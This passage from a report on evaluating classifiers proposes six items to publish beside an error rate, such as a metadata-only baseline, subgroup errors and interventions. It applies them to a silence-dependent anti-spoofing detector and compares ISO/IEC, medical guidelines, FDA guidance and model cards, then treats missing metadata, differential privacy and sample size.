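Developers may be tempted to reclassify an awkward variable as legitimate evidence after seeing the results. ISO/IEC makes this harder by requiring testers to write a plan beforehand that names the demographic variables and the size of effect that would matter. The standard sets no limit on the difference between groups, but notes that regulators and buyers can set one. If people disagree about a variable, an evaluator can publish the results with and without adjusting for it.

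### A minimum report

The earlier sections suggest six items to publish beside an error rate:

1. A metadata-only baseline, on the same test set as the classifier.
2. The miss rate and false alarm rate in each subgroup at one stated threshold, with the number of positives and negatives.
3. The change in score that goes with each nuisance variable, separately for positives and negatives. Each estimate needs a confidence interval that allows for repeated speakers or patients.
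4. The result of at least one intervention on the test data.
5. The error rate on data from a source that supplied no training examples.
6. A list of the variables that nobody measured, and of those that occur in only one class.

Sahidullah and colleagues' results for the older of their two anti-spoofing detectors would fill in much of this report.

| Item | Published result |
|---|---|
| Error rate | EER of 7.92% |
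| Metadata-only baseline | EER of 20.45% from the share of non-speech alone |
| Errors by subgroup | None by speaker or type of attack |
| Score effects | Slopes for noise and non-speech, without intervals |
| Intervention | Removing non-speech from genuine recordings raises the EER to 87.18% |
| New source | None |
| Not measured | Several changes at once, and other proportions of genuine speech |

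A reader who saw only the first row might think the detector was fairly good. The baseline and the intervention show that it depends heavily on silence. The missing subgroup errors and intervals would take little work to add, because the scores, speakers and attack types are already recorded. Adding a second database would take much more work.

The baseline is usually cheap too, and an intervention on the test data requires another scoring run but no retraining.

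### What standards and guidelines require

Developers used to compare models mainly by their performance on the whole test set, according to *Aspirations and Practice of Model Documentation* (2022). In *Model Cards for Model Reporting* (2018), Mitchell, Wu and colleagues proposed that every released model should come with a one- or two-page record breaking down its results by group and condition. They compare this to car safety, where testers introduced crash dummies with typically female characteristics only after researchers found that women were more likely to suffer serious head injuries in side impacts.

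The table compares the six items with the biometric standard, the medical guidelines and model cards.

| Item | ISO/IEC | Collins and colleagues | Mitchell and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| Metadata-only baseline | No | No, but authors give the number of cases for each data source | No |
| Errors by subgroup | Yes, for demographic groups | Yes, with confidence intervals | Yes, for groups of people, equipment and environments |
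| Score effects | Differences in scores between demographic groups | No | No |
| Intervention | No | No | No |
| New source | No, but testers report departures from operating conditions | No, but authors report differences between development and test data | No, but developers explain their choice of test data |
| Variables not measured | The plan describes controls for untested factors | Authors discuss limitations and state what is unknown | The card lists relevant factors separately from those tested |

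None of the three requires a metadata-only baseline or an intervention. The medical guidelines come close to requiring the baseline, because readers can calculate a hospital-only AUC from the number of patients and cases at each hospital, as with the pneumonia X-rays, but readers have to know to do this.

The biometric standard comes closest on scores. It holds the label fixed by defining separate measures for how scores differ between groups, one for same-person pairs and one for different-person pairs. Its example is a difference in means, but the definition covers other statistics, so a tester could compare the highest different-person scores, which cause the false alarms. The standard covers only demographic variables, not rooms or microphones, and gives no guidance on finding the cause of a difference. ISO/IEC has marked it for revision.

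The FDA's draft, which is not binding, puts more emphasis on equipment. It recommends reporting results by site and by data collection equipment, with confidence intervals, and says that test data should generally come from sites that supplied no development data. It warns that a shortcut, such as a ruler in photographs of melanomas, is particularly hard to find when the test data have the same flaw.

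STARD-AI, a 2025 guideline for studies of diagnostic accuracy, emphasises where the data came from, testing on outside data, and fairness, according to *Artificial Intelligence Reporting Guidelines in Dentomaxillofacial Radiology*. A review of such checklists, *Mapping and Quality Appraisal of Artificial Intelligence Preferential Reporting Checklists, Items, Guidelines*, lists length as a possible barrier to use. The checklist of Collins and colleagues has 52 parts. *TRIAGE* notes that papers on diagnostic AI frequently omit even basics such as subgroup results, uncertainty, the choice of threshold and the origin of the data. Adding six more items to a long checklist may therefore achieve less than persuading journals to require two or three of them.

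### Missing metadata, privacy and chance findings

A report can cover only the variables that someone recorded. *Benchmarking bias* (2023) extends model cards for medical images to non-social factors, but could include only those for which data were available.

Estimating a missing variable from the input can create a false association. ISO/IEC advises against inferring a person's demographic group from the same sample that the system is judging. If a tester measures the width of a face from the test photograph, lens distortion may affect both the measurement and the recognition score. Estimating noise from a recording may have the same problem, because an artificial voice could make the software mismeasure the noise. Noting the noise level at the time of recording avoids this.

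Some metadata exist but are private. Mitchell and colleagues suggest protecting the people in a test set with differential privacy, which adds random noise to published results so that nobody can tell whether a particular person was included. The noise distorts results most for small groups. At a common setting (a privacy parameter of 1), the noise added to a count of errors has a standard deviation of 1.4. This shifts the error rate by about 0.2 percentage points for a group of 600 people, but by about 24 points for a group of 6. An outside auditor with access to the private data could check the small groups without publishing their results.

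Recording more variables also produces more chance findings. ISO/IEC requires a test plan to state the sample size and the acceptable risks of reporting a difference that doesn't exist and of missing one that does. If one group has a miss rate of 1% and another 2%, a test at the 5% level needs about 2,300 independent positives in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference. If the 5% is divided equally among 20 such comparisons, each needs about 4,400 per group. The original VoxCeleb collection has only 1,251 speakers in total.

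An analyst can still search the test set for patterns that were not in the plan, but should label them as exploratory and check them on new data.
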